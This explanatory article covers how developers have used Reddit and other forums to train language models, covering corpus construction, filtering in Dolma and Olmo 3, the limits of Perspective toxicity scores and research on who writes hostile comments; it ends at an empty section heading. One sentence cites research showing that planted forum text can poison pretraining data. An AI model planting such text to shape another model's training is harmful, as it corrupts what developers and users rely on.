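# Training language models on Reddit and other online communities: effects on values and toxicity

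## Why developers train models on online forums

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. It learns from a corpus, a body of text that can exceed a trillion words, rather than from rules of grammar or conduct written by its developers. Part of that text comes from websites where people write to one another. Reddit, a common source, consists of user-run communities called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and moderators. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the difference between the two counts is the vote score. Developers have also used question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange and social networks such as Twitter and China's Weibo.

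Text from online forums contains many examples of how people talk, argue and help each other, but also insults, prejudice and bad advice. Researchers have therefore asked how much this text shapes a model's language and values, and whether filtering the text or training the model further changes the effect.

### How a model learns from a thread

Suppose that someone on a forum writes "My roommate keeps eating my food" and another user replies "Buy a small fridge with a lock."

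The developers' software first splits the exchange into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives the opening tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then checks which token really came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would receive a slightly higher probability another time. After "Buy a small fridge with a", the token "lock" becomes a little more likely. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, applied this objective to conversation. If S stands for the conversation so far and T for a reply with tokens t₁ to tₙ, then

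p(T | S) = p(t₁ | S) × p(t₂ | S, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | S, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Training raises this product for the replies in the corpus. The formula has no term for whether a reply is kind, true or wise. If the second user had written an insult, training would have made that insult more likely.

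A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Given the complaint about the roommate, it may produce advice, a joke or a second complaint, because all of these follow such posts on real forums. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that early base models had no explicit interface for following instructions. Developers add one in post-training. The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human labelers wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked several of the model's own answers from best to worst. A labeler might rank a calm suggestion to talk to the roommate above the answer about the fridge, and both above an insult. A second program, the reward model, learned from these rankings to score new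 answers, and OpenAI used the scores to train the model to give better ones. The effect can be large. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Developers still train models in these two basic stages. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a 2026 account of why assistants behave as they do, gives an internet forum conversation as one example of the text a model learns to continue in pretraining.

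### What forums supply that books and news do not

A forum thread preserves replies together with the messages that prompted them, which is what a developer needs to train a model to respond. Microsoft trained its chatbot DialoGPT on Reddit threads for this reason. Most books and news articles, by contrast, have one author who addresses many readers.

Online forums also provide informal language. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) recommends chat logs and social media as a source of colloquial expressions, and *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) calls social media text essential for pretraining despite the bias and violence it may contain. Meta trained OPT, a general-purpose model, on Reddit comments along with books, news and web pages (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). However, the 2025 survey warns that a model trained on too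 much conversational text can perform worse, because it may treat an instruction or a direct question as the start of a chat.

Question-and-answer sites pair a problem with proposed solutions, often technical ones. An eighth of the training corpus for Google's chatbot LaMDA came from programming documents, including pages from such sites.

Votes give developers an easy way to tell what readers thought of a text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only on pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. *Datasets for Large Language Models* points out that vote counts can also supply preference data, meaning records of which of two texts people liked better.

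Finally, some forums record everyday moral conflicts along with a verdict. On the subreddit r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a personal dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Books and newspapers seldom cover such ordinary quarrels, and almost never include a tally of opinions. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model trained to predict people's moral judgments using some situations from that subreddit.

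### The early conversational models

Developers' demand for conversational data is clearest in five systems from 2019 to 2022. DialoGPT's dialogue data came entirely from Reddit, although some versions started from GPT-2, which had been trained on web pages. Its developers excluded many subreddits and removed replies that matched a list of offensive phrases. The model still occasionally produced toxic replies, so they did not release the code for generating replies.

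Google followed with Meena, which was trained only on public social media conversations. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes the data without naming the platforms. The researchers also tested whether versions of Meena that were better at predicting such text were better at conversation. They measured each version's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts unseen text poorly, and had crowdworkers judge whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the human scores. This gave developers a strong argument for more conversational data and larger models. The scores did not measure manners or morals, so a cruel reply could still score well if it was sensible and specific.

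*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes BlenderBot, which Facebook pretrained only on Reddit comments. The developers considered Reddit broad in topic but noisy, and they wanted conversations between two people rather than group discussions. They therefore trained the model further on much smaller sets of dialogues by crowdworkers, who were instructed not to use toxic or biased language.

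With LaMDA, conversation became one part of a general corpus. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that dialogue from public forums made up 50 percent of it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), who compared the corpora of 17 models in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, report the same proportion for Google's PaLM. The PaLM developers, quoted in *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023), list "social media conversations" among the contents of their 780-billion-token corpus.

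| Model | Year | Forum or social media share of the pretraining corpus | Size of the whole corpus | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 2019 | 100% (Reddit), not counting GPT-2's earlier training | 147 million exchanges, 1.8 billion words | Zhang and colleagues |
| Meena | 2020 | 100% (social media) | 867 million context-and-reply pairs, 40 billion words | Adiwardana and colleagues |
| BlenderBot | 2020 | 100% (Reddit) | 1.5 billion comments | *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* |
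| LaMDA | 2022 | 50% (public forums) | 1.56 trillion words | Thoppilan and colleagues |
| PaLM | 2022 | 50% (forums, social media and other conversations) | 780 billion tokens | Longpre and colleagues |

Half was unusually high for a general-purpose model even then. In the same comparison, dialogue made up 28 percent of the training data for Google's GLaM and 2 percent for Meta's LLaMA, and GPT-3 had no dialogue category. The developers of these models' successors mostly do not disclose their data mixtures. *Dolma* (2024) notes that Google listed conversational data as an ingredient of PaLM 2 but did not give its share. Researchers studying how forum text affects current assistants must therefore usually reason from older or more open models.

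### What a toxicity score means

Much of the research on harmful language in models relies on Perspective API, a free service that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help publishers sort reader comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. Perspective is a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text from 0 to 1. According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, the score reflects how closely the text resembles comments that people had called toxic.

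Researchers usually turn the score into a yes or no with a cut-off, most often 0.5. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) counted text above 0.5 as toxic in *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used test of toxic output. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building corpora, dropped Reddit conversations that scored 0.5 or more. The 0.5 cut-off is a convention, and Perspective's documentation suggests anything from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

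Researchers disagree about what the score measures. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, which no real corpus resembles. If a score of 0.8 is a sound probability for that balanced set, the odds that the comment is toxic are 4 to 1. In a corpus where only 5 percent of comments are toxic, and where toxic and other comments look much as they did in the balanced set, the odds fall to 4 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.21, which is a probability of roughly 17 percent. A comment exactly at the 0.5 cut-off would be no more likely to be toxic than one picked at random. Higher scores still identify texts that are more likely to be toxic, but a score of 0.8 can't be read as an 80 percent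 probability without knowing how common toxicity is in the corpus.

Perspective's scores also differ from human judgments. In a small check by three of the RealToxicityPrompts researchers, their own judgments agreed with Perspective on 88 percent of 100 web documents and 80 percent of 100 texts by GPT-2. This agreement is reasonable on average but leaves room for systematic error. Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Hartmann and colleagues collect examples of the resulting errors. The sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests, while hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge go undetected. An abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the program without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later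 version, the number of prompts scored as toxic fell by 49 percent, so scores from different years are not safely comparable. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the closure of the service for the end of 2026, after which researchers will no longer be able to use it to check old results.

People often disagree about what is toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 17,280 participants rated comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, a largely anonymous message board. They disagreed to some extent on 85 percent of the comments.

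### Toxicity and values

Toxicity is a property of language. A model's values are what it approves of, advises or prefers, as far as its answers show this, whether or not it has any inner conviction. A polite answer can express worse values than a rude one. A model might answer the complaint about the roommate by courteously suggesting laxatives in the leftovers, and a toxicity classifier would detect little toxicity. "Stop whining and talk to him, you idiot" is rude but contains better advice. A chatbot can also agree with someone else's offensive comment, as DialoGPT sometimes did, without using an offensive word itself.

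To measure a model's values, researchers have to compare what it endorses with some standard of what it should endorse. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote a list of safety objectives for LaMDA, covering problems such as harmful suggestions and unfair bias, and had crowdworkers label its responses against them. The Delphi researchers compared a model's judgments of everyday acts with people's judgments. The results of both methods depend on whose standard the researchers adopt. Toxicity scores have the same problem, but it tends to be harder to see because the result is a number.

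Toxicity and values overlap. An attack on an ethnic group is rude and also expresses contempt, so filtering such attacks out of a corpus may change both. But a lower toxicity score is not by itself evidence that a model's advice or preferences have improved.

### Text, links and votes

A forum can shape a model in three ways, most directly through its text. BlenderBot learned to produce replies by predicting Reddit comments, and its phrasing, tone and some of its opinions came from the commenters.

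Reddit users can also shape a corpus by sharing links, without writing any of its text. The author of a news article in GPT-2's corpus may never have visited Reddit, but the article is there because a Reddit user shared it. Figures for the share of dialogue in a corpus don't measure this influence. Longpre and colleagues, for example, list GPT-2's corpus as 100 percent web text, with no dialogue. A developer who removed every Reddit comment from a corpus would still leave this influence in place.

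Developers can use votes and verdicts to train a model on which texts or actions people favored. If they train a reward model to score the higher-voted of two replies above the other, it may learn to give high scores to qualities that voters tend to reward, such as confidence or humor, even if those qualities are rare in the threads. Verdicts from r/AmITheAsshole can serve as the correct answers to moral questions, so that a model learns the crowd's judgment without having to imitate its language. Developers can also combine votes with links, as OpenAI did for GPT-2, whose training corpus included only web pages linked from Reddit posts with enough upvotes. The effects of each kind of data have to be studied separately, because an experiment in which a model picks up insults from the text of threads does not show what the same model would learn from the votes.

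## How a discussion thread becomes training text

OpenAI built WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Other developers have used the Reddit discussions themselves. They have to turn each branching thread into a single sequence of text, and they discard many comments in doing so.

### WebText

OpenAI started from about 45 million links with a vote score of at least 3. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, it had just over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. It also removed all Wikipedia pages, because many tests of language models draw on Wikipedia.

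The training text did not include the comments beneath the links, however many there were. Reddit users in effect chose the linked pages by voting for those they found useful, interesting or funny.

Reddit's influence grew with GPT-3. OpenAI trained that model partly on WebText2, an enlarged version of WebText with 19 billion tokens. WebText2 made up about 4 percent of the text OpenAI had assembled, but 22 percent of the text it sampled for training. GPT-3 therefore went through WebText2 almost three times, and through less than half of the much larger general web crawl.

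OpenAI did not release WebText, so other developers built public imitations. Zhang and colleagues included one, OpenWebText2, in the corpus for Meta's OPT, along with Reddit comments and text from the technology forum Hacker News. Reddit users thus influenced OPT both by writing comments and by choosing links.

### Flattening a thread

A Reddit thread is a tree. Its root is a submission, the post that opens the discussion, and users can reply to the submission or to any comment below it. A language model processes text as a single sequence of tokens, so before training, developers have to flatten the tree by deciding which comments belong in the same document and in what order.

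Suppose that the complaint about the roommate drew five comments.

```
Submission: a roommate keeps eating the writer's food
├── A: suggests a small fridge with a lock
│   └── B: asks where it would fit in a tiny room
│       └── C: suggests the space under the desk
└── D: describes at length how a calm talk solved the same problem
    └── E: thanks the writer of D
```

For OPT, Zhang and colleagues kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread. In the example, they would keep A, B and C but discard D, arguably the best advice, because it drew only one reply. This method cut OPT's Reddit corpus by about 66 percent. A chain grows long when people keep answering one another, whether they are solving a problem or quarreling, so its length is a weak indicator of quality.

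The paper *Dolma* compares three other methods. Dolma itself is an open corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models together with their training data.

| Method | What it yields for the sample thread |
|---|---|
| Longest chain (OPT) | One document with A, B and C; D and E drop out |
| Separate items (Dolma) | Six documents: the submission and each comment on its own |
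| Partial threads (Dolma) | Three documents: the submission, the dialogue A–B–C and the dialogue D–E |
| Full threads (Dolma) | One document with all six texts, indented like computer code to show who answers whom |

In the partial format, a limit on depth breaks longer dialogues into snippets.

To choose among the three layouts, the institute's researchers trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. They kept the architecture and training settings constant and changed only the layout of the Reddit text. They compared the models on standard tests of science questions, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning. The models trained on separate items did best. The researchers suspected that the formatting needed to preserve a dialogue interferes with learning, and that threads bring in short and repetitive comments. They left both ideas for later work. As an example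 of the second, a full thread has to include comment E's few words of thanks, whereas a minimum length removes them when E stands alone.

The Dolma experiment was controlled, but its tests did not measure conversation, manners or moral judgment. Separating the comments also removes the link between message and reply that made Reddit attractive for training DialoGPT. A document with a single comment has no conversation S in DialoGPT's formula, so training raises only p(T), the probability of the comment by itself, and not p(T | S). A model can learn from such documents what an insulting comment looks like and how one usually begins, but not what kind of message provokes one, unless the commenter quotes it. This limitation follows from the training objective, but the Dolma experiment did not test how much it matters for a model's behavior.

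OPT offers some indirect evidence that chains are good training material for conversation. Zhang and colleagues tested the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, on ConvAI2, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters. They measured perplexity, for which lower scores are better. OPT scored 10.8, close to the 10.2 of BlenderBot, even though only BlenderBot had received extra training on dialogues of this kind. A model of 2.7 billion parameters pretrained on Reddit alone scored 18.9. Surprised by OPT's result, the researchers checked whether the test conversations had leaked into its corpus. They searched for the first test conversation and did not find it, and OPT did equally well on a test set that had never been public. Still, OPT was far larger than the other two models and its corpus included many other sources, so we can't tell from this comparison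 how much the chains contributed.

### One comment's path through Dolma

The finished Dolma corpus keeps Reddit posts and comments as separate items. The rest of its procedure is also published, and it starts from monthly archives covering 2005 to March 2023. These came from Pushshift, a project that collected and redistributed Reddit's posts and comments.

Suppose comment D has 640 characters, 15 upvotes and 3 downvotes, and appeared in a subreddit about shared housing.

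| Step | Rule in Dolma | Comment D |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Every submission and comment becomes a separate document | Loses the complaint it answers |
| Language | A classifier must give the text a score of at least 0.5 for English | Passes |
| Length | At least 500 characters for a comment and 400 for a submission; at most 40,000 for either | Passes with 640 |
| Votes | A comment needs a vote score of at least 3 | Passes with 12 |
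| Status | Nothing that its author deleted or marked "over 18", or that moderators removed | Passes |
| Subreddit | Nothing from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits | Passes |
| Toxicity | Two classifiers look for hateful and obscene language | Passes, because its tone is calm |
| Personal data | No email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses | Passes |
| Duplicates | Only one copy of identical texts | Stays; exact copies elsewhere go |

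The length rule probably changes the character of the text most. It requires comments to have at least 500 characters, or roughly 100 words. This removes "Buy a small fridge with a lock" however many people voted for it, and "Stop whining and talk to him, you idiot" before any toxicity classifier has scored it. A long, bitter rant can still pass. The rule thus removes many short insults along with jokes, thanks and brief practical answers, and the remaining text comes from people who write at length. The researchers set a lower minimum for submissions because the samples they read suggested that submissions were of better quality than comments.

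The two stated reasons for the vote threshold are that comments deep in a thread tend to score lower and that material that stirs up emotional arguments does too. The first reason concerns a comment's position more than its content. Comment C, three levels down in the sample thread, may score low simply because few readers scroll that far.

The subreddit list excludes whole communities, including their harmless comments. The researchers merged several existing lists of banned subreddits and added every subreddit in which users had tagged more than 10 percent of posts as not safe for work.

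The Dolma software also treats personal data more strictly in Reddit comments than on web pages. If a web page contains up to five email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses, the software replaces each with a placeholder. If a Reddit comment contains any, it removes the whole comment, because comments are short. For example, if the writer of D had added a phone number and an offer to talk, the software would remove all of D.

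The last step removes duplicates, including "copypasta", blocks of text that users repeatedly paste as a joke. The software uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of the texts it has already processed. The filter catches every exact repeat but occasionally flags a new text as a duplicate. Copypasta with a word or two changed gets through because the filter compares whole documents.

The resulting collection has 80 billion tokens according to the paper's description of the Reddit data, but 89 billion according to its overview of the whole corpus. The larger figure is about 3 percent of Dolma. The average Reddit document has about 190 words, compared with more than 500 for a web page.

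It is less clear how much the filters removed. *Dolma* gives 378 million posts as the starting point but also lists 377 million Reddit documents in the finished corpus. Rules this strict must have removed more than 1 percent of the material, since the 500-character minimum alone would exclude most ordinary replies. BlenderBot's developers had already trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments in 2020. Most likely, the 378 million figure was counted after filtering and the starting number was much higher.

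### Whether Reddit text improves a model

Dolma tested several mixtures of web pages, code, reference works and books. It did not measure what its Reddit collection added to the whole, because the collection was not ready in time for these experiments.

In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained models with and without the Reddit portion of a later Dolma version and found no consistent gains from adding it. They wrote that they had no strong intuition about why it did not help. They left Reddit out of the corpus for OLMoE, another Allen Institute model, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for any one token. Web pages make up 95 percent of that corpus, and most of the rest is code, scientific papers and mathematics.

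One possible reason is that OLMoE's web pages came from DCLM-Baseline, whose developers had tried many selection methods and kept those that raised scores on common tests. This may have left little room for Reddit text to improve the same scores. The result also doesn't show whether Reddit text would have made OLMoE better at conversation or ruder. Developers who judge a source by exam-style tests have little reason to keep forum text, even if models learn something from it that the tests don't cover.

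### Olmo 3 and the Reddit flashcards

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's next large corpus, which has no separate Reddit source in pretraining. Its 5.9 trillion tokens come from web pages (76 percent), academic PDFs (14 percent), computer code (7 percent) and small amounts of mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Size is unlikely to explain Reddit's absence, because the researchers included Wikipedia, which had fewer than 4 billion tokens, while Dolma's Reddit collection had at least 80 billion.

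Reddit text also appears in midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining in which developers use selected text to strengthen particular skills. Olmo 3's midtraining mix has 100 billion tokens, of which 5.9 billion come from a dataset named Reddit-to-Flashcards. The researchers chose subreddits on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite pairs of a submission and a comment as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. For instance, a question about volcanoes and a good reply might become a one-line question with four possible answers. The average flashcard is about 58 tokens long.

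The rewriting removes most of what makes forum text distinctive. Slang, insults, digressions and the back-and-forth of a dispute don't belong on a flashcard, and GPT-4o mini supplies the wording. The information in the comment can survive, including any mistake the commenter made. The roommate thread would not reach this stage because its subject isn't academic. Comment D passed every filter in Dolma but would not appear in the flashcards.

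Ettinger and colleagues tested the flashcards by continuing to train two copies of a model. One received 10 billion tokens of web text, while the other received 5 billion tokens of web text and 5 billion of flashcards.

| Test | Web text only | Half flashcards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 55.6 | 58.8 | +3.2 |
| ARC (multiple-choice school science) | 78.1 | 80.7 | +2.6 |
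| GenQA (questions answered in the model's own words) | 53.4 | 52.5 | −0.9 |
| BasicSkills (simple arithmetic, reasoning and coding) | 80.4 | 79.9 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math problems) | 22.4 | 21.2 | −1.2 |
| Minerva (harder math problems) | 6.1 | 4.5 | −1.6 |
| MultiPL-E (programming in several languages) | 9.6 | 11.2 | +1.6 |
| HumanEval (programming in Python) | 16.0 | 14.5 | −1.5 |

The two largest gains are on multiple-choice tests, which have the same form as the flashcards, so some of the benefit may come from practice with the format rather than from Reddit's content. In the same work, question-and-answer pairs that Nvidia had generated from ordinary web pages raised scores on multiple-choice questions outside science and mathematics by 1.9 points, almost as much as the Reddit flashcards, which raised them by just over 2. Comparing the Reddit flashcards with flashcards made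 from textbooks, instead of with plain web text, would have better shown what Reddit itself contributes.

The flashcards make up about 0.1 percent of the base model's training text, but that figure somewhat understates their influence. The researchers kept task-formatted data out of pretraining partly because it tends to have an outsized effect on test results.

### Forum pages in a general web crawl

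Leaving out Reddit as a separate source does not remove forum text from a corpus. Most large corpora rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, including many kinds of forums and comment sections. The software that extracts text from these pages flattens threads largely as a side effect, because it strips out the layout and keeps the words in roughly the order they appear.

General cleaning rules then affect forum text in ways their designers may not have considered. Dolma deletes paragraphs without closing punctuation from its web pages. This helps remove menus and buttons, but it also removes comments like "lol same". The software for Olmo 3 removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy. When several people on a forum quote the same long message before answering it, some of their answers may lose the quotation that gives them context.

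It is hard to tell from the published figures how much forum text remains. The Allen Institute's WebOrganizer can classify web pages by topic and by format, and its formats include question-and-answer forums and comment sections, but Ettinger and colleagues sorted the Olmo 3 pages only by topic. If forums made up only 2 percent of the corpus's 4.5 trillion web tokens, they would still contribute about 90 billion tokens, as much as the entire Reddit portion of Dolma.

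Reddit also has a less visible influence on which web pages enter these corpora. To rate pages for quality, Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web pages. One source of good examples was ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the subreddit r/explainlikeimfive, where users ask for simple explanations. The others were collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. The researchers then used the ratings to decide how often each page appeared in training. In an example they give, the lowest-rated 40 percent of pages drop out and the top 5 percent appear seven times.

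A page written by someone who has never used Reddit can therefore be given more weight because it resembles a helpful Reddit answer. The effect is similar to WebText's, but with a classifier in place of individual votes. Ettinger and colleagues took the idea from DCLM, the project behind OLMoE's web pages, whose classifier also used ELI5. The OLMoE experiment compared a corpus with Reddit comments to a corpus that Reddit answers had already helped to select. This is another reason not to treat the experiment as a test of training without Reddit.

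### Access to Reddit's text

Researchers can no longer collect Reddit text the way the Dolma team did. According to *Dolma*, Pushshift stopped distributing its archives after Reddit changed the terms for automated access, and copies now circulate through file-sharing networks and some web archives. In 2024 Reddit signed agreements to sell access to Google, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and to OpenAI. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in California, alleging that the company had used Reddit content for training without permission and that its software had continued to visit the site after Anthropic said it had stopped. Anthropic disputed the claims. In October 2025 Reddit sued the search company Perplexity, the data provider SerpApi and two other firms in New York. It accused the data firms of getting around Google's technical barriers to copy Reddit posts from search results, and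 Perplexity of using such data. SerpApi rejected the allegations, and Perplexity replied that it summarizes and cites Reddit discussions and does not train models on them.

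## Who writes on forums, and how much of it is hostile

Only some people use a forum, only some users write, a few of those write a great deal, and moderators remove some of the posts. Each of these selections changes whose language and views a model learns from, so a corpus built from a forum is not a sample of public opinion.

### Who uses Reddit

Nearly four in ten US adults belong to an online community, such as a Facebook group, a video game or a Reddit forum (Anderson, *Online Community and Connection in America*, 2026). A quarter of US adults use Reddit, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of 5,511 people. In 2021 the share was 18 percent (Gottfried and Park, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, 2025).

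| Group of US adults | Share who use Reddit, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Men | 27% |
| Women | 23% |
| Ages 18–29 | 40% |
| Ages 30–49 | 35% |
| Ages 50–64 | 18% |
| Ages 65 and over | 6% |
| High school or less | 12% |
| Some college | 27% |
| College graduates | 36% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 20% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 32% |

Men make up about 54 percent of Reddit's adult users in the United States, based on 2026 usage rates and assuming the population has about as many men as women. Usage differs more by age, education and politics than by sex. Graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as people who never went to college. People under 30 are still the most likely to use the site, but the next age group probably supplies more users because it covers twenty years instead of twelve. People often describe Reddit's users as mostly young men, which is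 no longer accurate. The usual source is Pew Research Center's 2016 report *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*, which found that 71 percent of the people who got news on Reddit were men and 59 percent were under 30. Those figures describe only Reddit's news readers, at a time when only 4 percent of adults used the site.

These surveys are an imperfect guide to who wrote the training data. They leave out teenagers and everyone outside the United States, and they count people who only read or vote. They also describe current users, whereas the Reddit text in Dolma dates from 2005 to March 2023, so much of it was written by an earlier and smaller group.

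### A corpus counts words, not people

A hypothetical example shows how much unequal participation can matter. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 2,500 use a local forum and 1,000 have written at least one comment there. Together, those 1,000 people have written a million words. Ten of them, or 1 percent, wrote half of the words, at 50,000 each. The other 990 wrote about 505 words each.

Suppose also that six of the ten heavy writers think it is fine to eat a roommate's food without asking, and that 99 of the other 990 agree. For simplicity, everyone spends the same share of their words on the subject.

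| | People | Words written by them |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy writers who approve | 6 | 300,000 |
| Other writers who approve | 99 | 50,000 |
| All who approve | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) | 350,000 of 1,000,000 (35%) |

A tenth of the writers hold this view, but they wrote more than a third of the text. A model trained on the forum learns from the text and has no record of how many people wrote it. Moderation can also change this view's share of the text, even when opinion in the town stays the same. If moderators banned two of the six heavy writers and deleted their comments, the share would fall to 28 percent, or 250,000 of the remaining 900,000 words.

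Participation on Reddit is also very unequal. In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) studied a random sample of about a million accounts that had commented between 2005 and 2022. The accounts averaged 124 comments each, but 1,200 of them, or 0.12 percent, had made more than 10,000 each. Those accounts must have written at least 12 million of the sample's 123.6 million comments, or about a tenth. The true concentration is higher, because the sample excluded accounts with 50,000 comments or more to avoid bots.

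Blumer and Kleinberg scored every comment with Perspective and found that average toxicity on Reddit rose with the number of comments a person had made. Because heavy users write more of the text, a corpus of Reddit comments is more hostile than a survey of users would suggest. A 2023 study by Kumar and colleagues, cited in *The Constant in HATE* (Tufa, Markov and Vossen, 2024), found that abusive accounts made up less than 4 percent of Reddit's accounts but wrote 33 percent of all its comments. That 33 percent includes the comments from those accounts that were not abusive.

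Some writers are not taking part in the discussion. Blumer and Kleinberg found that 27 percent of accounts with more than 100,000 comments had "bot" in their names. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that people can also plant text in public comment sections, and that some of it can get through to training corpora.

Moderators remove only a small part of what people post. Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices*, examined Reddit discussions of news articles from January 2020 to June 2021. Moderators removed 2.8 percent of comments under links to reliable news sites and 2.0 percent under links to sites that regularly publish false information. Rules may also deter people from posting some comments, but removal rates don't measure this effect. Reddit sometimes bans whole subreddits, but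 a ban doesn't delete copies that developers have already made. GPT-2's corpus included pages linked from subreddits that Reddit later banned.

### Pseudonyms, anonymity and restraint

Reddit users can post under a pseudonym, but the name stays attached to their comments, so other people can look up what they wrote before and moderators can ban them. Some people avoid this by opening a throwaway account for a single purpose. Hanley and Durumeric found that accounts less than a week old posted 2.6 percent of the links to unreliable news sites, compared with 0.9 percent of the links to reliable ones.

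4chan is closer to anonymous. It does not require an account, most posts appear under the name "Anonymous", and old threads disappear from the site. The politics board, /pol/, gives each writer an identifier that lasts for only one thread. Researchers can therefore measure the share of /pol/ posts that are hostile, but not the share of writers who post them.

*The Online Disinhibition Effect* (2004), by the psychologist John Suler, gives the standard argument that such conditions loosen restraint. People who can't be identified don't expect to answer for what they write. They also can't see the reader's face, may wait hours for a reply, and see no sign of anyone in authority. People hold back more in person, where these conditions are absent. Suler argued that the effect can be good or bad, because the same conditions encourage people both to insult strangers and to confide in them. Without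 these conditions, a subreddit like r/AmITheAsshole would probably receive fewer honest confessions.

In *Effects of Anonymity, Invisibility, and Lack of Eye-Contact on Toxic Online Disinhibition*, Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012) had 142 people discuss a dilemma in pairs by online chat. They varied whether the partners knew each other's identity, could see each other and could make eye contact. Lack of eye contact increased hostile messages more than anonymity did. Requiring real names would not restore eye contact, so it might do little to reduce hostility.

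There is also evidence that people can be more aggressive under their own names. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analyzed more than 500,000 comments on a German petition website, where commenters could choose whether to be named. Those who gave their names were more aggressive on average. The researchers argued that people who attack a public figure for breaking a moral rule believe they are in the right and want the credit. Because the commenters chose for themselves, the comparison does not show what would happen if a site required real names.

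Anonymity is less able to explain differences between sites with similar naming rules. Blumer and Kleinberg compared Reddit with the discussion pages where Wikipedia's editors argue over articles. Both sites let people write without giving their real names. On Reddit the most active users were the most toxic, while on Wikipedia they were the least toxic. On both sites, people who joined before about 2013 tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, and people who joined later tended to become more toxic. Neither site began or stopped requiring real names at that point, so something else must have changed. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia's strongly enforced norms help explain the difference between the sites, but leave the cause of the reversal open.

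### Ordinary people and habitual trolls

Hostile comments may come from a small group of hostile people or from ordinary people in certain situations. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested the second possibility in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*. They gave 667 online participants either easy or hard puzzles, to put them in a better or worse mood, and then asked them to comment on a news article that already had either neutral or hostile comments below it. Among participants who had easy puzzles and saw neutral comments, 35 percent of posts were trolling, defined broadly to include insults and off-topic provocation. Hard puzzles or hostile comments alone raised the share to almost half, and both together raised it to 68 percent. Because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, the result is good evidence that the situation itself affects whether people troll.

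Lasting differences between people matter too. Blumer and Kleinberg found that Reddit users who went on to comment most were already more toxic in their first comment, before the site had much time to influence them. The two findings are compatible, because people can start at different levels of hostility and still all become ruder in a thread full of insults.

*Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (Shankaran and Sharma, 2024) examined whether earlier comments influence the toxicity of later ones, using about a million Reddit comments from eight subreddits that tolerate profanity. It reported a correlation of about 0.63 between a comment's toxicity and the average toxicity of the branch it started. That average includes the starting comment, which inflates the correlation. For a comment with one unanswered reply, the overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7, even if the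 two scores were unrelated and equally variable. The paper's comparison of each comment with the ones above it is more useful. The comment directly above, which Dolma's format separates from the reply, mattered most, and toxicity usually faded within two or three levels of replies. The study did not control for topic, so an inflammatory subject may have provoked both a toxic comment and the toxic replies to it.

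### How much of Reddit is toxic

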